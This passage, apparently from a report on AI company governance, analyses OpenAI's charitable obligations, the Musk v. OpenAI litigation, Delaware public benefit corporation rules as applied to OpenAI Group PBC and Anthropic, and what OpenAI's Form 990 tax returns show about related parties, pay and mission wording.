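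The letter is much weaker on the original purpose. A fair price preserves an asset's monetary value but not a duty to publish it. In 2019 OpenAI moved "substantially all" of the intellectual property developed at the nonprofit, along with all its employees, to the for-profit. This left the nonprofit, which had promised to seek to open source technology, with little technology. The letter does not discuss the open-source sentence. It takes the mission from the OpenAI Charter, a 2018 web page, and calls it "the Nonprofit's Charter", which readers could easily mistake for the certificate.

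### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk's lawsuit gave a court the chance to decide some of what the certificate requires. He had given OpenAI about $38 million between 2016 and 2020, including $12.7 million for office rent. In August 2024 he sued in federal court in California, and he later argued that his gifts had created a charitable trust that required OpenAI to be open source and to remain a nonprofit. His claim was about the terms of his gifts, and the certificate was one piece of evidence for them.

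In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to halt OpenAI's restructuring while the case continued. She wrote that whether a trust existed "remains a toss-up" (quoted in Law360, *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*). Fortune (2025) reported that she would have been inclined to block the change if the donations had created a trust.

Musk first had to show standing. California's attorney general had refused to let him sue on the state's behalf. OpenAI argued in its brief that he had no right to sue on his own behalf either, because he had given the money through intermediaries, first a charity called YC.org and then donor-advised funds at Vanguard and Fidelity. A donor to such a fund gives up ownership of the money and can only advise where it goes. OpenAI also argued that under California law even a direct donor could not sue without a right to get the property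 back.

The judge rejected these arguments on 15 January 2026. She considered it enough that Musk had advised the funds to give to OpenAI and that they had done so. She also followed the *Restatement (Third) of Trusts*, an influential summary of US trust law, under which a settlor, the person who creates a trust, can sue to enforce it. She disagreed with OpenAI's argument that California courts had never adopted that rule. An appeals court could take a different view, because the previous edition of the *Restatement* expressly excluded settlors.

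The judge also applied a California statute on who may sue over charitable assets, although OpenAI argued that the statute did not apply to a Delaware corporation. She applied it because OpenAI had its headquarters, main activities and charitable assets in California. A charity incorporated in Delaware can therefore be subject to another state's law on charitable assets.

Musk had standing to sue over a trust, but he still had to prove that one existed. Under California law he needed evidence that the donor intended to create a trust, that the trust held property, and that its purpose was charitable. Under the *Restatement*, a gift to a charity creates a trust if it is for a specific purpose, such as medical research, but not if it is for the charity's general purposes.

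OpenAI argued that Musk's gifts were general. Its tax filings and audited accounts had reported no restricted donations, and Musk had not objected, although he had access to them. The restrictions his lawyers named were the same as those in the certificate, the OpenAI Charter and other public documents, which in OpenAI's view applied to every gift. To support this, the brief cited *Pacific Home* and *Oberly v. Kirby*, a 1991 Delaware case in which the court treated a gift to a charitable corporation as subject to its certificate and bylaws. OpenAI thus relied on the rule that a certificate limits how a charity may use its assets, but denied that those limits gave Musk a trust of his own to enforce.

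Musk testified that he had attached the two terms to his gifts. The judge found a genuine dispute about whether he had, and left it for trial. She also rejected the idea that a donor's condition must go beyond what the charity already promises. A donor can give money to a research hospital for medical research, and Musk could likewise have given to an open-source nonprofit on the condition that it stay open-source and nonprofit. The certificate's wording made the alleged terms plausible, but it could not settle the question for either side, and Musk still had to show that he had given the money on those terms.

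The case ended without a decision on whether there had been a breach. On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial, a nine-member jury found that Musk had sued too late because he had known about OpenAI's conduct before 5 August 2021, three years before he sued (Swift and Miller, 2026, *Musk loses US court battle against OpenAI, Altman after three-week trial*). Musk had argued that the breach was not complete, or that he was not aware of it, until Microsoft's investment in 2023. OpenAI pointed to earlier events, namely the end of his direct donations in 2017 and the creation of the for-profit in 2019, as the Daily Journal reported.

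Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* explained that the verdict was advisory, which left the decision to the judge. She adopted it and dismissed the claims for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment as untimely (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy had told the jury that the money came with no conditions, so there was no trust to enforce (Michigan Public, 2026). The jury did not decide whether she was right, because it answered only the questions about the time limit (The Decoder, 2026). The Decoder also reported that Musk announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. Anyone who describes the result as final or under appeal should first check the court's docket to see whether he has filed one.

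Neither the verdict nor the January ruling shows whether OpenAI kept to its certificate. The verdict also did not decide whether an attorney general could bring a claim over the same assets, because the time limit depended on what Musk knew.

### The five questions applied to the open-source sentence

The 2015 sentence is still widely quoted as a promise that OpenAI broke. The five questions give a more exact account:

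1. **Which legal entity carries the obligation?** OpenAI, Inc., now the OpenAI Foundation. The subsidiary that received the technology in 2019 has governing documents of its own.
2. **What exactly must it do?** It must "seek" to open source technology "when applicable". This is a duty to try, with no deadline, no list of technologies and no test of when the duty applies. A board that never considered publishing anything would be hard to defend. One that considered a release and refused it on safety grounds would probably be safe.
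3. **Toward whom does it owe this?** The directors owe their duty to the charitable purpose. The public is meant to benefit, but the sentence gives no individual a right to a copy of the software.
4. **Who can enforce it in court?** Mainly the attorneys general. On Judge Gonzalez Rogers's reading of the California statute, a current director or officer could sue over a breach of a charitable trust, and so could a donor who had made open-sourcing a condition of a gift. Musk tried as a donor and ran out of time.
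5. **Who can change it, and by what vote?** The directors, by a majority. They replaced it in April 2020, so it binds no later technology. It could still matter for technology that the nonprofit paid for before then, but only if a court accepts that an amendment cannot release earlier assets.

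## What public benefit corporation filings require

The certificate that OpenAI's directors rewrote in 2020 governs the nonprofit, but OpenAI Group PBC builds and sells the models. OpenAI Group and Anthropic each have their own certificate, and both are public benefit corporations, a type of company that Delaware created in 2013. The rules for these companies are in eight short sections of the state's General Corporation Law, numbered 361 to 368. They change a few points of ordinary company law, which otherwise still applies.

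### Naming a public benefit

Under section 362 of the Delaware Code, a PBC's certificate must state in its heading that the company is a PBC and must name at least one specific public benefit in its statement of purpose. A benefit can be almost any good effect, or reduction of a bad one, on people, communities or interests other than stockholders in their capacity as stockholders. The statute's examples range from artistic to technological effects. The state does not judge whether the benefit is worthwhile or measurable.

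Anthropic's named public benefit is to build and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term good. OpenAI Group PBC has the same mission as its nonprofit parent. Both only loosely meet the requirement that the benefit be "specific". Anyone could check a promise to plant a tree for every sale by counting the trees, but a company can describe nearly all its work as benefiting humanity.

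Section 363 bars a nonprofit corporation that has no stock from merging with a PBC. OpenAI therefore could not have turned its charity into a business by merging it with a PBC. It instead recapitalized the for-profit subsidiary and kept the charity above it.

### The duty to balance

Section 365 requires directors to balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of the people affected and the named benefit, but it assigns them no weights or order of priority. Suppose a board is deciding whether to delay a model's release by three months for extra testing. The delay would cost revenue but might prevent harm. The directors could lawfully choose either course, provided they took all three interests into account.

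The web page for Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* says PBC status "requires" this balancing. In practice, directors have the latitude that Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* described in 2023, because section 365 also protects them when someone challenges the balance they struck.

A balancing decision satisfies a director's fiduciary duties if it is informed, disinterested and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". A stockholder challenging the decision would have to show that it failed one of these tests, and showing that the directors gave safety too little weight would not be enough. Owning the company's stock does not by itself count as a conflict of interest, which matters at AI companies because directors may hold very valuable shares.

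Directors also face little financial risk. Delaware lets a company's certificate of incorporation excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty or bad faith. Under section 365, a director without a conflict who fails to balance the required interests does not count as disloyal or acting in bad faith for this purpose, unless the certificate says otherwise. If the certificate has the usual clause excusing directors from damages, a stockholder who won a lawsuit over balancing could get a court order changing the company's conduct, but probably no money from the directors.

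Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press, in an article republished by ABC News, that the real test of a public benefit corporation comes when the public benefit becomes costly. The statute gives directors legal protection if they accept that cost, and nearly as much if they refuse it.

### Who can sue over the balance

Members of the public cannot sue to enforce the balancing requirement, even when the certificate names humanity as the beneficiary. Under section 365, directors owe them no duty, and section 367 limits suits over balancing to stockholders with large enough holdings. Neither section gives the attorney general a role. Someone injured by an AI model might still sue for negligence, as they could with any company.

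Shareholders who sue must together own at least 2% of the company's outstanding shares. If the shares trade on a national securities exchange, a combined holding with a market value of at least $2 million on the day they sue is also enough.

| | Anthropic (listed) | OpenAI Group PBC (unlisted) |
|---|---|---|
| Company value used here | $1.75 trillion, at the close of its first day of trading | About $500 billion, at the October 2025 recapitalization |
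| 2% of that value | $35 billion | $10 billion |
| $2 million alternative | Yes: about 24,100 shares at the $83 offer price | No |
| Smallest holding that qualifies | $2 million | $10 billion |

At the offer price of $83, a $2 million holding is 24,097 shares, rounded up. A higher price on the day of the suit would reduce that number. Stockholders can also pool their shares, so 241 people with 100 shares each would have enough at the offer price. The $2 million test is easier to meet for any listed company worth more than $100 million, and for Anthropic it reduces the required holding by a factor of 17,500.

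The OpenAI figure is an estimate based on the OpenAI Foundation's stake. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) put that stake at about $130 billion, or 26% of the common equity, which implies a total of $500 billion. By September 2026 the stake was worth close to $200 billion, according to Not For Private Gain (2026). If it was still 26%, the 2% threshold had risen to about $15 billion. The Foundation and Microsoft would each meet it alone, but most employees and smaller investors would need to join with many other shareholders.

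OpenAI could lower this barrier by listing its shares. *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026) reported that OpenAI said it had not decided on timing when it submitted its confidential draft in June 2026. In September, Not For Private Gain cited reports of a listing in 2027 or sooner. OpenAI had not listed by 19 November, when Anthropic became the first major AI lab to do so. Anyone relying on the 2% test later should check EDGAR first, since OpenAI would have to file a registration statement publicly before selling shares on an exchange.

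A lower threshold for suing would not necessarily favour the public. Investors can sue under the same section whether they think the directors spent too much on safety or too little, and the first group is probably larger.

A campaigner who bought $2 million of shares might still be unable to sue over balancing. Such suits will often be derivative, meaning that a stockholder sues on the company's behalf, and Delaware generally requires the stockholder to have owned shares when the disputed decision was made. Someone who bought shares after a dangerous model came out would usually be too late to sue over its release. The ownership threshold covers only the duty to balance, so a stockholder with a single share could probably still sue if the company failed to send the report that section 366 requires.

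### What a PBC has to report

At least once every two years, a PBC must give its stockholders a statement about how it has promoted the public benefit and the interests of the people it affects. The statement must contain:

- the objectives the board has set;
- the standards it has adopted to measure progress;
- factual information based on those standards;
- an assessment of how well the company has done.

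The board sets the objectives and chooses how to measure them. Section 366 does not require the company to publish the statement or have an outsider check it, but the certificate or bylaws may require publication, an outside check, or more frequent statements. Those documents can show whether a PBC's public report is compulsory.

Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) goes beyond the statutory minimum, because it is public and the company says it will publish one every year. It contains a foreword by Daniela Amodei, the company's president, an assessment under five "pillars", a closing commentary from the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) and an appendix. Anthropic calls its named public benefit its "charter", and the pillars describe what success would look like:

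1. The technical problems of AI safety are solved.
2. AI safety is a universal practice backstopped by law.
3. AI strengthens democracy and global stability.
4. AI expands prosperity and human flourishing.
5. AI's benefits are shared by everyone.

The pillars make a very broad purpose easier to discuss, but they also show how much a company can decide for itself. Anthropic's web page explains the third pillar partly as democracies holding the lead in AI. People would disagree about whether that is essential to humanity's long-term benefit, and the certificate's wording doesn't settle the question. Experts quoted in the Associated Press article also said that Anthropic has wide leeway over how to measure its benefit to society.

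Amodei writes that she would not expect anyone to take the company's progress "on faith", and her foreword includes facts that outsiders could check. Security specialists used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to find more than 33,000 serious flaws in widely used software. The World Health Organization's Africa office now produces its situation report on an Ebola outbreak in under an hour, instead of up to a day. A reader could ask the WHO about the Ebola example. These useful applications are evidence for the fourth and fifth pillars, but they reveal little about whether the technical problems of AI safety are closer to being solved.

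The report's table of contents lists no auditor's statement or outside certification. The closest thing to an independent review is the commentary from the trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic. But they help govern the company because they can elect directors, and an auditor would normally have to be more independent than that.

Unless Anthropic's certificate or bylaws require a public report, the company could stop publishing one and send its stockholders the statutory statement instead. OpenAI has less freedom because its 2025 memorandum of understanding (MOU) with California provides for OpenAI Group PBC to report publicly at least once a year, and neither side can end the MOU alone.

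### How a company stops being a PBC

Delaware has made it easier for a company to stop being a PBC. Justia's *Certain amendments and mergers; votes required; appraisal rights* (2019) reproduces an older version of section 363, which required the approval of two-thirds of the voting stock for an ordinary corporation to become a PBC or for a PBC to give up that status. The legislature has since removed both requirements, so older guides to the PBC form give the wrong figure. The present section 363 deals only with nonprofits.

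A company can now drop its PBC status through an ordinary amendment to its certificate. The board must propose the amendment, and holders of a majority of the outstanding voting stock must approve it. Some classes of stock may also have a separate vote. The certificate can set a stricter requirement, which matters a great deal when voting power is concentrated. According to Anthropic's registration statement, for example, a single share for the founders' company carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters. Any further protection for Anthropic's PBC status has to come from its certificate or from the trust.

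xAI, which gave up its benefit status in May 2024, shows how quietly a company can do so. It was a benefit corporation in Nevada, so the Delaware rules did not apply. Its stated aim was to "create a material positive impact on society and the environment, taken as a whole", according to The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*. The article also says that Nevada law required an outsider to assess the company's compliance every year and required xAI to publish a report. On paper, this was stricter than Delaware's private statement every two years.

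MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* reported in 2025 that xAI had given up its public benefit corporation status. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a campaign group, had found the state filings. A Dailymotion summary of CNBC's report adds that xAI never published the impact reports expected of a public benefit corporation. The campaign group accused xAI of using the status for publicity, though the filings do not prove it. The filings show that the company could give up the status without the public noticing for about a year.

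### OpenAI Group PBC's certificate

OpenAI Group PBC could not stop being a public benefit corporation as easily, because its certificate gives the OpenAI Foundation a veto over changes to the public benefit article. Delaware accepted the 30-page certificate at 8:07 a.m. on 28 October 2025, according to Donovan's *OpenAI Officially Forms Delaware Public Benefit Corporation*. The state currently charges $68 for a plain copy. Not For Private Gain cites a free copy on the document-hosting site DocumentCloud and reported no known amendments as of September 2026.

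The MOU published by the California Attorney General quotes or describes the main clauses of the certificate. It is dated 27 October, the day before the certificate took effect, so it describes a document that OpenAI had not yet filed. Not For Private Gain's 2025 statement cites the filed version by article number, which helps confirm that the promised clauses are there.

Article III contains the mission, which the MOU requires to be identical to the nonprofit's. For most business decisions, such as pricing or advertising, the mission is one of the three interests directors must balance. Not For Private Gain warned in May 2025 that the mission would not come first unless the certificate changed this default, and the final certificate changed it only for safety and security.

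The certificate does not incorporate the OpenAI Charter, although the MOU requires the company to publish the Charter. In it, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first. Not For Private Gain points out that this promise would have to be in the certificate to bind the PBC legally.

### What the Class N stock controls

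The Foundation's power over the company comes from its Class N stock. While the Foundation holds this stock, OpenAI Group PBC needs its written approval for six kinds of action.

| Action that needs the Foundation's approval | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Amending the Corporate Governance Guidelines | The company cannot rewrite these internal rules alone |
| Amending any part of Article III | Protects the mission |
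| Agreeing to or completing a "Deemed Liquidation Event" or a sale of material assets | Prevents a sale of the business from bypassing the Foundation |
| Issuing more Class N stock | Keeps the Foundation's special powers from passing to others |
| Issuing or creating other stock that votes on the election of directors, with an exception for some Class B stock | Protects the power to appoint the board |
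| Changing the certificate or bylaws in a way that disproportionately harms the Class N holder | Covers indirect attacks on the same rights, including through a merger |

The exception for Class B stock covers shares issued in acquisitions and the authorization of more Class B shares. This suggests that Class B stock carries some voting power over directors, since OpenAI would hardly need the exception otherwise. The voting rights the certificate gives that class are therefore worth checking.

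These vetoes prevent the company from acting alone, but the Foundation can consent to any of the changes. It can also give up the Class N stock altogether, and the MOU leaves that decision to the Foundation's board. California is entitled to 21 days' notice before the Foundation agrees to certain changes, including a change to the PBC's mission.

The Foundation has the exclusive power to appoint directors, but its power to remove them is not exclusive. According to Delaware News (2025), the Foundation has "the sole power and authority to appoint" directors "as well as the power to remove" them. The MOU makes the same distinction. OpenAI correctly says on its website that the Foundation can replace directors at any time, but a reader could easily conclude from this that nobody else can remove them.

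Under Article V, as Not For Private Gain describes it, a two-thirds stockholder vote can remove a director, but stockholders other than the Foundation may remove no more than a third of the board in any 12 months, or three directors on a board of nine. The Foundation would appoint the replacements, so the other stockholders could remove a director they thought too cautious but could not choose the successor.

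The vote would be hard to win with the ownership OpenAI reported at the recapitalization. If every share carries one vote and the Foundation votes its 26% against removal, about 90% of the remaining shares would have to support it. Microsoft, with roughly 27%, would have to agree, because the other holders have only 47% between them. New share issues could weaken the Foundation's position by diluting its stake. Even a small chance of removal might influence a director who wants to keep the job. Not For Private Gain argues that any such removal power weakens the nonprofit's control.

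### The mission-only rule

On safety and security issues, the certificate requires the directors of OpenAI Group PBC to consider only the mission, not the stockholders' financial interests "or any other interest". According to the MOU, this clause is consistent with section 141(a) of Delaware's General Corporation Law, under which a board manages the company except where the law or the certificate provides otherwise. Not For Private Gain cites the second paragraph of Article III for the rule, so the Foundation's veto over changes to that article should also protect the rule.

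In deciding whether to spend three more months on testing, directors of an ordinary PBC could weigh the lost revenue against the reduction in risk. Under the rule, OpenAI's directors would have to ignore the loss to investors and ask which choice better serves the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity.

Money could still enter the discussion indirectly. A director might argue that the delay would harm the mission because the company needs the revenue to stay ahead of less careful developers. The rule forbids weighing investors' interests for their own sake, but it does not clearly forbid this argument. Without detailed minutes of the board's discussion, an outsider would find it hard to tell whether the director believed the argument or used it as a pretext.

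The rule may also conflict with Delaware's PBC statute. Section 365 requires the board of every PBC to balance three interests and makes no exception for a certificate that says otherwise. Under section 361, the PBC rules prevail where they differ from general company law. An investor could therefore argue that a clause based on section 141(a), which is part of that general law, cannot remove the balancing duty. OpenAI could reply that section 365 concerns the management of the company as a whole and lets directors give one interest decisive weight in one area, and that investors took their shares under a certificate that contained the rule. OpenAI's argument seems stronger, especially as Delaware's attorney general made the rule a condition of not opposing the recapitalization, but only a court could settle the point.

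How far the rule applies also depends on who decides what counts as a safety or security issue. Under the MOU, the rule covers everything that members of the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) do in that role. Beyond that, the PBC's board must initially classify its own decisions. The MOU also requires a contract giving the SSC an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI had neither published that contract nor explained how it interprets "safety and security" by September 2026.

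The rule would plainly cover a decision to release a model that could help someone build a biological weapon. It is less clear whether it covers lobbying against a safety law or deciding how much computing power to set aside for safety research. Not For Private Gain regretted that the rule does not expressly cover lobbying, and later asked whether the SSC had reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. If the board treats a decision as commercial, the ordinary balance applies and investors' interests count again.

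The SSC could take up the matter itself, since its own decisions fall under the rule. But in September 2026 its chair, Zico Kolter, was the only Foundation director who did not also sit on the PBC's board, so any other directors on the committee would be questioning a classification made by a board they also sat on. A court could overrule the classification, but only if someone with standing learned of the decision and sued.

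## What OpenAI's tax returns show about related parties and pay

Each year, OpenAI's nonprofit has to tell the IRS on Form 990 who its directors are, what they earn and which companies it controls. A charity has to do little under the form except answer truthfully. The form is still useful to outsiders, who seldom learn how the directors reached a decision, because its questions stay much the same from year to year and changes in the answers are easy to spot.

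On 17 November 2025, Sam Altman signed OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024. He declared, "under penalties of perjury", that it was true, correct and complete to the best of his knowledge and belief. Wilfully signing a tax return without believing it true in every material matter is a federal felony that carries up to three years in prison.

OpenAI's tax returns contain some honest mistakes. The 2024 return mentions a program called "OpenAI Foundation Scholars", which was OpenAI Scholars a year earlier, and describes the nonprofit as governing "all of OpenAI Foundation", which is the nonprofit's own new name. Someone seems to have replaced the old name throughout. The 2023 return dates Altman's removal as chief executive to 19 November 2023, although the board announced it on 17 November. It also omits Mira Murati, whom the board named interim chief executive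 on 17 November. A single phrase or date from a return is therefore weak evidence unless another record supports it.

### Reading the form

| Part of the return | What it covers | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Parts I and III | Mission and main activities | The organization chooses the wording |
| Part VI | The board, its policies, changes to governing documents | Mostly yes-or-no answers |
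| Part VII and Schedule J | Pay from the nonprofit and from related organizations | Most equity is missing, as are most of a subsidiary's staff |
| Schedule B | Large donors | The public copy leaves out their names |
| Schedule L | Loans, grants and business dealings with insiders | It covers dealings with the nonprofit, not with its subsidiaries |
| Schedule R | Related entities and the nonprofit's dealings with them | It does not list a subsidiary's other investors |
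| Schedule O | Explanations of other answers | It comes near the end, and many readers never reach it |

A related organization is, broadly, one that the nonprofit controls, one that controls the nonprofit, or one under the same control. In recent years, OpenAI's related organizations have been the for-profit companies.

In Part VI, an organization must state whether it has made significant changes to its governing documents since it filed its previous return. OpenAI answered no for 2023 and yes for 2024. Because the answer covers the time between filings, the 2024 return includes changes up to November 2025, including those made at the recapitalization. OpenAI's one-sentence explanation in Schedule O was that the corporation changed its name to OpenAI Foundation on 28 October 2025. Only the amendment itself would show whether anything else changed that day. OpenAI's candour in 2020 can be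 checked the same way, since the first return it filed after rewriting its purpose that April should have reported the change.

The yes-or-no answers can mislead without Schedule O. One question is whether the organization followed a written policy for evaluating joint ventures with taxable companies and protecting its tax-exempt status. OpenAI answered yes for both 2023 and 2024, then wrote in Schedule O that it "does not have a written joint venture policy" covering its for-profit subsidiaries. Instead, it said it had kept control of the subsidiaries, required their governing documents to put charitable purposes ahead of maximizing profits, and required contracts with the nonprofit to be on market terms or better. These safeguards probably protect the charity more than a written policy would.

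Schedule O also shows that OpenAI tightened its handling of conflicts of interest. According to the 2023 return, the secretary reminded directors and officers of the conflict-of-interest policy once a year. By the next year's return, they had to complete an annual disclosure form, and the board's audit committee oversaw the process. The completed forms are not public.

### Before and after the 2019 subsidiary

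ProPublica's *Openai Inc* page lists figures from every return for 2016 to 2024. In the table, "pay" means reportable compensation, which is roughly the amount on an employee's tax form, without benefits. All of Altman's pay came from related organizations.

| Year | Revenue | Assets at year end | Highest pay from the nonprofit alone | Highest pay including related organizations | Altman's pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
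| 2016 | $13.8 million | $2.7 million | Ilya Sutskever, $1,900,000 | Ilya Sutskever, $1,900,000 | $0 |
| 2017 | $33.2 million | $10.5 million | Ilya Sutskever, $748,908 | Ilya Sutskever, $748,908 | $0 |
| 2018 | $50.0 million | $25.9 million | John Schulman, $541,667 | John Schulman, $541,667 | $0 |
| **2019: subsidiary takes over** | $31.9 million | $31.0 million | Christopher Olah, $286,073 | David Luan, $492,765 | $24,143 |
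| 2020 | $3.5 million | $21.4 million | Shivon Zilis, $200,000 | Chris Clark, $352,538 | $55,108 |
| 2021 | $11,728 | $20.0 million | Reiichiro Nakano, $196,272 | Chris Clark, $360,600 | $58,333 |
| 2022 | $44,485 | $18.8 million | Rosemary Campbell, $120,000 | Chris Clark, $375,000 | $62,400 |
| 2023 | $5.4 million | $22.7 million | Chris Clark, $50,000 | Chris Clark, $375,000 | $64,957 |
| 2024 | $0.7 million | $14.7 million | Chris Clark, $12,933 | Greg Brockman, $240,176 | $65,638 |

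The returns through 2018 show a working laboratory. The nonprofit spent $51.5 million that year, and its best-paid people were researchers. In 2019 its spending fell to $3.3 million as staff moved to the for-profit subsidiary. The 2019 return lists about -$1.3 million for ordinary salaries and wages. The subsidiary may have reimbursed the nonprofit for staff costs, but the extracted figures don't explain the negative amount.

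By 2024 the nonprofit had one employee and was mainly a small grant-maker. It gave away $7.6 million, including $4.9 million in research grants under the name "Superalignment", OpenAI's term for controlling AI systems that are more capable than people. Its revenue had depended on a few large gifts. Contributions rose from $1,611 in 2022 to just over $5 million in 2023, then fell to $4,433 in 2024. The public copy of the return does not show who gave the $5 million.

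The nonprofit's balance sheet was a poor guide to its wealth. It showed $14.7 million at the end of 2024, nearly all of it cash. It showed no visible value for the nonprofit's capped and residual stakes in the for-profit companies, and OpenAI reported in Schedule R that the nonprofit had no income or loss from them that year. Ten months later, at the recapitalization, the Foundation exchanged those stakes for one worth about $130 billion.

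The New York Times has since obtained the 2025 return. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes the newspaper's report that the Foundation held about $140.2 billion in equity at the end of that year, plus rights to about $26.8 billion in shares. That is more than 11,000 times the assets it had reported a year earlier. Much of the difference comes from changes in what the Foundation owned and how it recorded those holdings, so the figures don't measure one year's growth.

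### Who pays OpenAI's directors and officers

Part VII lists every director and officer, but only the five best-paid other employees of the nonprofit itself. Little was missing from the list in 2018, but after the researchers moved to the subsidiary, most of them dropped off it, however much they earned. The highest pay in the table therefore fell by 87% between 2016 and 2024, while OpenAI became one of the world's most valuable private companies. This drop is not evidence that pay at OpenAI fell.

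Part VII also lists average weekly hours for the nonprofit and for related organizations. For 2024, Altman reported 5 hours for the nonprofit and 35 for related organizations. Clark, the treasurer and secretary, reported 10 and 30. OpenAI wrote in Schedule O that a related organization had set Clark's pay and that the nonprofit's share reflected a conservative estimate of the time he gave it.

The most important change in the pay figures is that all eight outside directors were paid in 2024, after none were in 2023. The amounts ranged from $53,494 for Zico Kolter to $143,702 for Lawrence Summers and totaled $971,226. All of it came from related organizations, so the directors whose job was to control the business on the charity's behalf received their fees from companies the charity controlled. A few directors had received money this way before, among them Zilis and Will Hurd in 2021 and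 2022, but most had served unpaid.

The arrangement does not show that any director put the business first. The charity had little income of its own, and the fees were small compared with what large companies pay their boards. Under IRS instructions, a director can receive reasonable pay for board service and still count as independent, and OpenAI counted eight of its nine directors as independent in 2024. But "independent" has a narrower meaning on this form than many readers would expect, so anyone quoting the figure should mention the fees.

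Equity is a much larger gap in the reported pay. On Schedule J, filers must state whether anyone listed in Part VII took part in an equity-based pay arrangement. OpenAI answered that three people did in 2023 and three in 2024, through "profits interests" in a related organization. A profits interest is a right to share in a business's future profits and growth, but not in its existing value. If the business shut down on the day of the grant, the holder would get nothing, so OpenAI gave the interests a liquidation value of $0. The interests could later become very valuable, even though they added nothing to the pay columns when OpenAI granted them.

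An organization that answers yes on the form must list the people and the amounts. OpenAI gave only the number of people, which was three in both 2023 and 2024. The 2024 Schedule J gives detailed pay for three people (Clark, Brockman and Sutskever), but they may not be the three counted, since the 2023 schedule gives detailed pay for only two. Altman told a US Senate hearing in May 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI. The returns are consistent with that but cannot confirm it, because they do not name the holders.

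### Related companies and insiders

Schedule R is one of the best free sources for an entity chart, because it gives each company's name, its tax number if it has one, and the entity directly above it. At the end of 2024 the nonprofit controlled OpenAI GP LLC, which controlled OpenAI Holdings LLC, OpenAI Global LLC, Aestas LLC and OpenAI LLC. Companies in Ireland, Singapore, France, Japan, Britain and Canada were below OpenAI LLC. OpenAI's *Related Organizations and Unrelated Partnerships* (2022), the equivalent schedule for 2021, is a starting point for an earlier chart. Both schedules describe the structure before the recapitalization.

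| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Related entities on Schedule R | 6 | 13 |
| Lease of facilities or other assets to a related company | $2,426,005 | No |
| Sharing of paid employees | $62,675 | No |
| Reimbursement from a related company for expenses | $535,966 | Yes, no amount given |
| Services from a related company | No | Yes, no amount given |
| Sharing of facilities or other assets | No | Yes, no amount given |
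| Business dealings with insiders | No | No |

All the 2023 amounts were for dealings with OpenAI Global LLC. OpenAI gave no amounts for 2024, perhaps because each type of dealing fell below the form's reporting threshold.

OpenAI reported leasing $2.4 million worth of facilities or other assets to its subsidiary in 2023, at fair market value, but the same return shows no rental income. The subsidiary may have paid a landlord directly, or OpenAI may have set the rent against its own costs. Neither would be improper, but a reader cannot use the return, including Schedule O, to check whether the charity received a fair price for what it provided.

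Schedule R also has columns for the nonprofit's percentage ownership of each company and its share of the company's income and assets. OpenAI left them blank in both years. The schedule mentions that investors' profits were capped, but not who the investors were, how high the caps were or what else OpenAI had promised them.

ProPublica flags conflict-of-interest transactions only in OpenAI's returns for 2016 and 2017, before the for-profit subsidiary existed. Its summary does not describe the transactions, so readers have to look them up in Schedule L of the full returns. For 2023 and 2024, OpenAI answered no to every question about loans or grants to insiders and business with them.

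### A test: Altman's stake in Reddit

In May 2024 OpenAI announced a partnership with Reddit, the discussion site, that gave OpenAI access to Reddit's content. In the announcement, OpenAI disclosed that Altman, the chief executive of the charity that controlled the OpenAI group, was a Reddit shareholder. It said that its chief operating officer had led the deal and its independent directors had approved it. Reddit's share-sale filing that February had listed Altman and entities affiliated with him as owners of nearly 9% of its stock.

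The Reddit deal does not appear in the 2024 return, and the form's rules probably did not require it to. The questions that lead to Schedule L cover business between the nonprofit itself and an insider, an insider's family or a company in which insiders hold more than 35%. Altman's stake in Reddit was far below that level. The contract was also almost certainly with one of the for-profit companies, since the nonprofit sold no products and had one employee. Either fact alone would keep the deal off the schedule.

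OpenAI's "no" was therefore probably correct, but it isn't evidence of whether the deal was fair. The useful evidence about the deal came from OpenAI's announcement and the other company's securities filing. If OpenAI sells shares to the public, its registration statement will have to describe significant transactions in which its directors or executives have a material interest, including transactions with its subsidiaries.

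The count of independent directors in Part VI covers slightly more than Schedule L. Under the IRS instructions, a director is not independent if he or she had dealings with a related organization of a kind and size that Schedule L would cover. OpenAI counted eight directors as independent, which implies that none of the eight had such dealings in 2024. But the return gives only the total, and the 35% threshold still applies to companies the directors partly owned.

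### The mission statement and the word "safely"

OpenAI describes its mission in Parts I and III of its tax return. The wording has changed five times since 2016.

| Returns for | Mission statement |
|---|---|
| 2016 and 2017 | To advance digital intelligence in the way most likely to benefit humanity as a whole, without needing to make a financial return; to help the world build safe AI; to share plans and capabilities openly |
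| 2018 and 2019 | Drops the passage about sharing openly |
| 2020 | Drops "as a whole" after "humanity" |
| 2021 | To build "general-purpose artificial intelligence" that benefits humanity; OpenAI will itself develop and deploy safe AI |
| 2022 and 2023 | Adds "safely" before "benefits humanity" |
| 2024 | "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity" |

The 2024 version removed the word "safely", the phrase "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", and the separate goal of developing and deploying safe AI. Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor of management at Tufts University, pointed out in Claims Journal (2026) that the change coincided with OpenAI's move from a nonprofit toward a business increasingly focused on profit, and that OpenAI was facing several lawsuits over the safety of its products. Fortune (2026) reported concern that the company would give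 safety less weight as it tried to earn more for investors.

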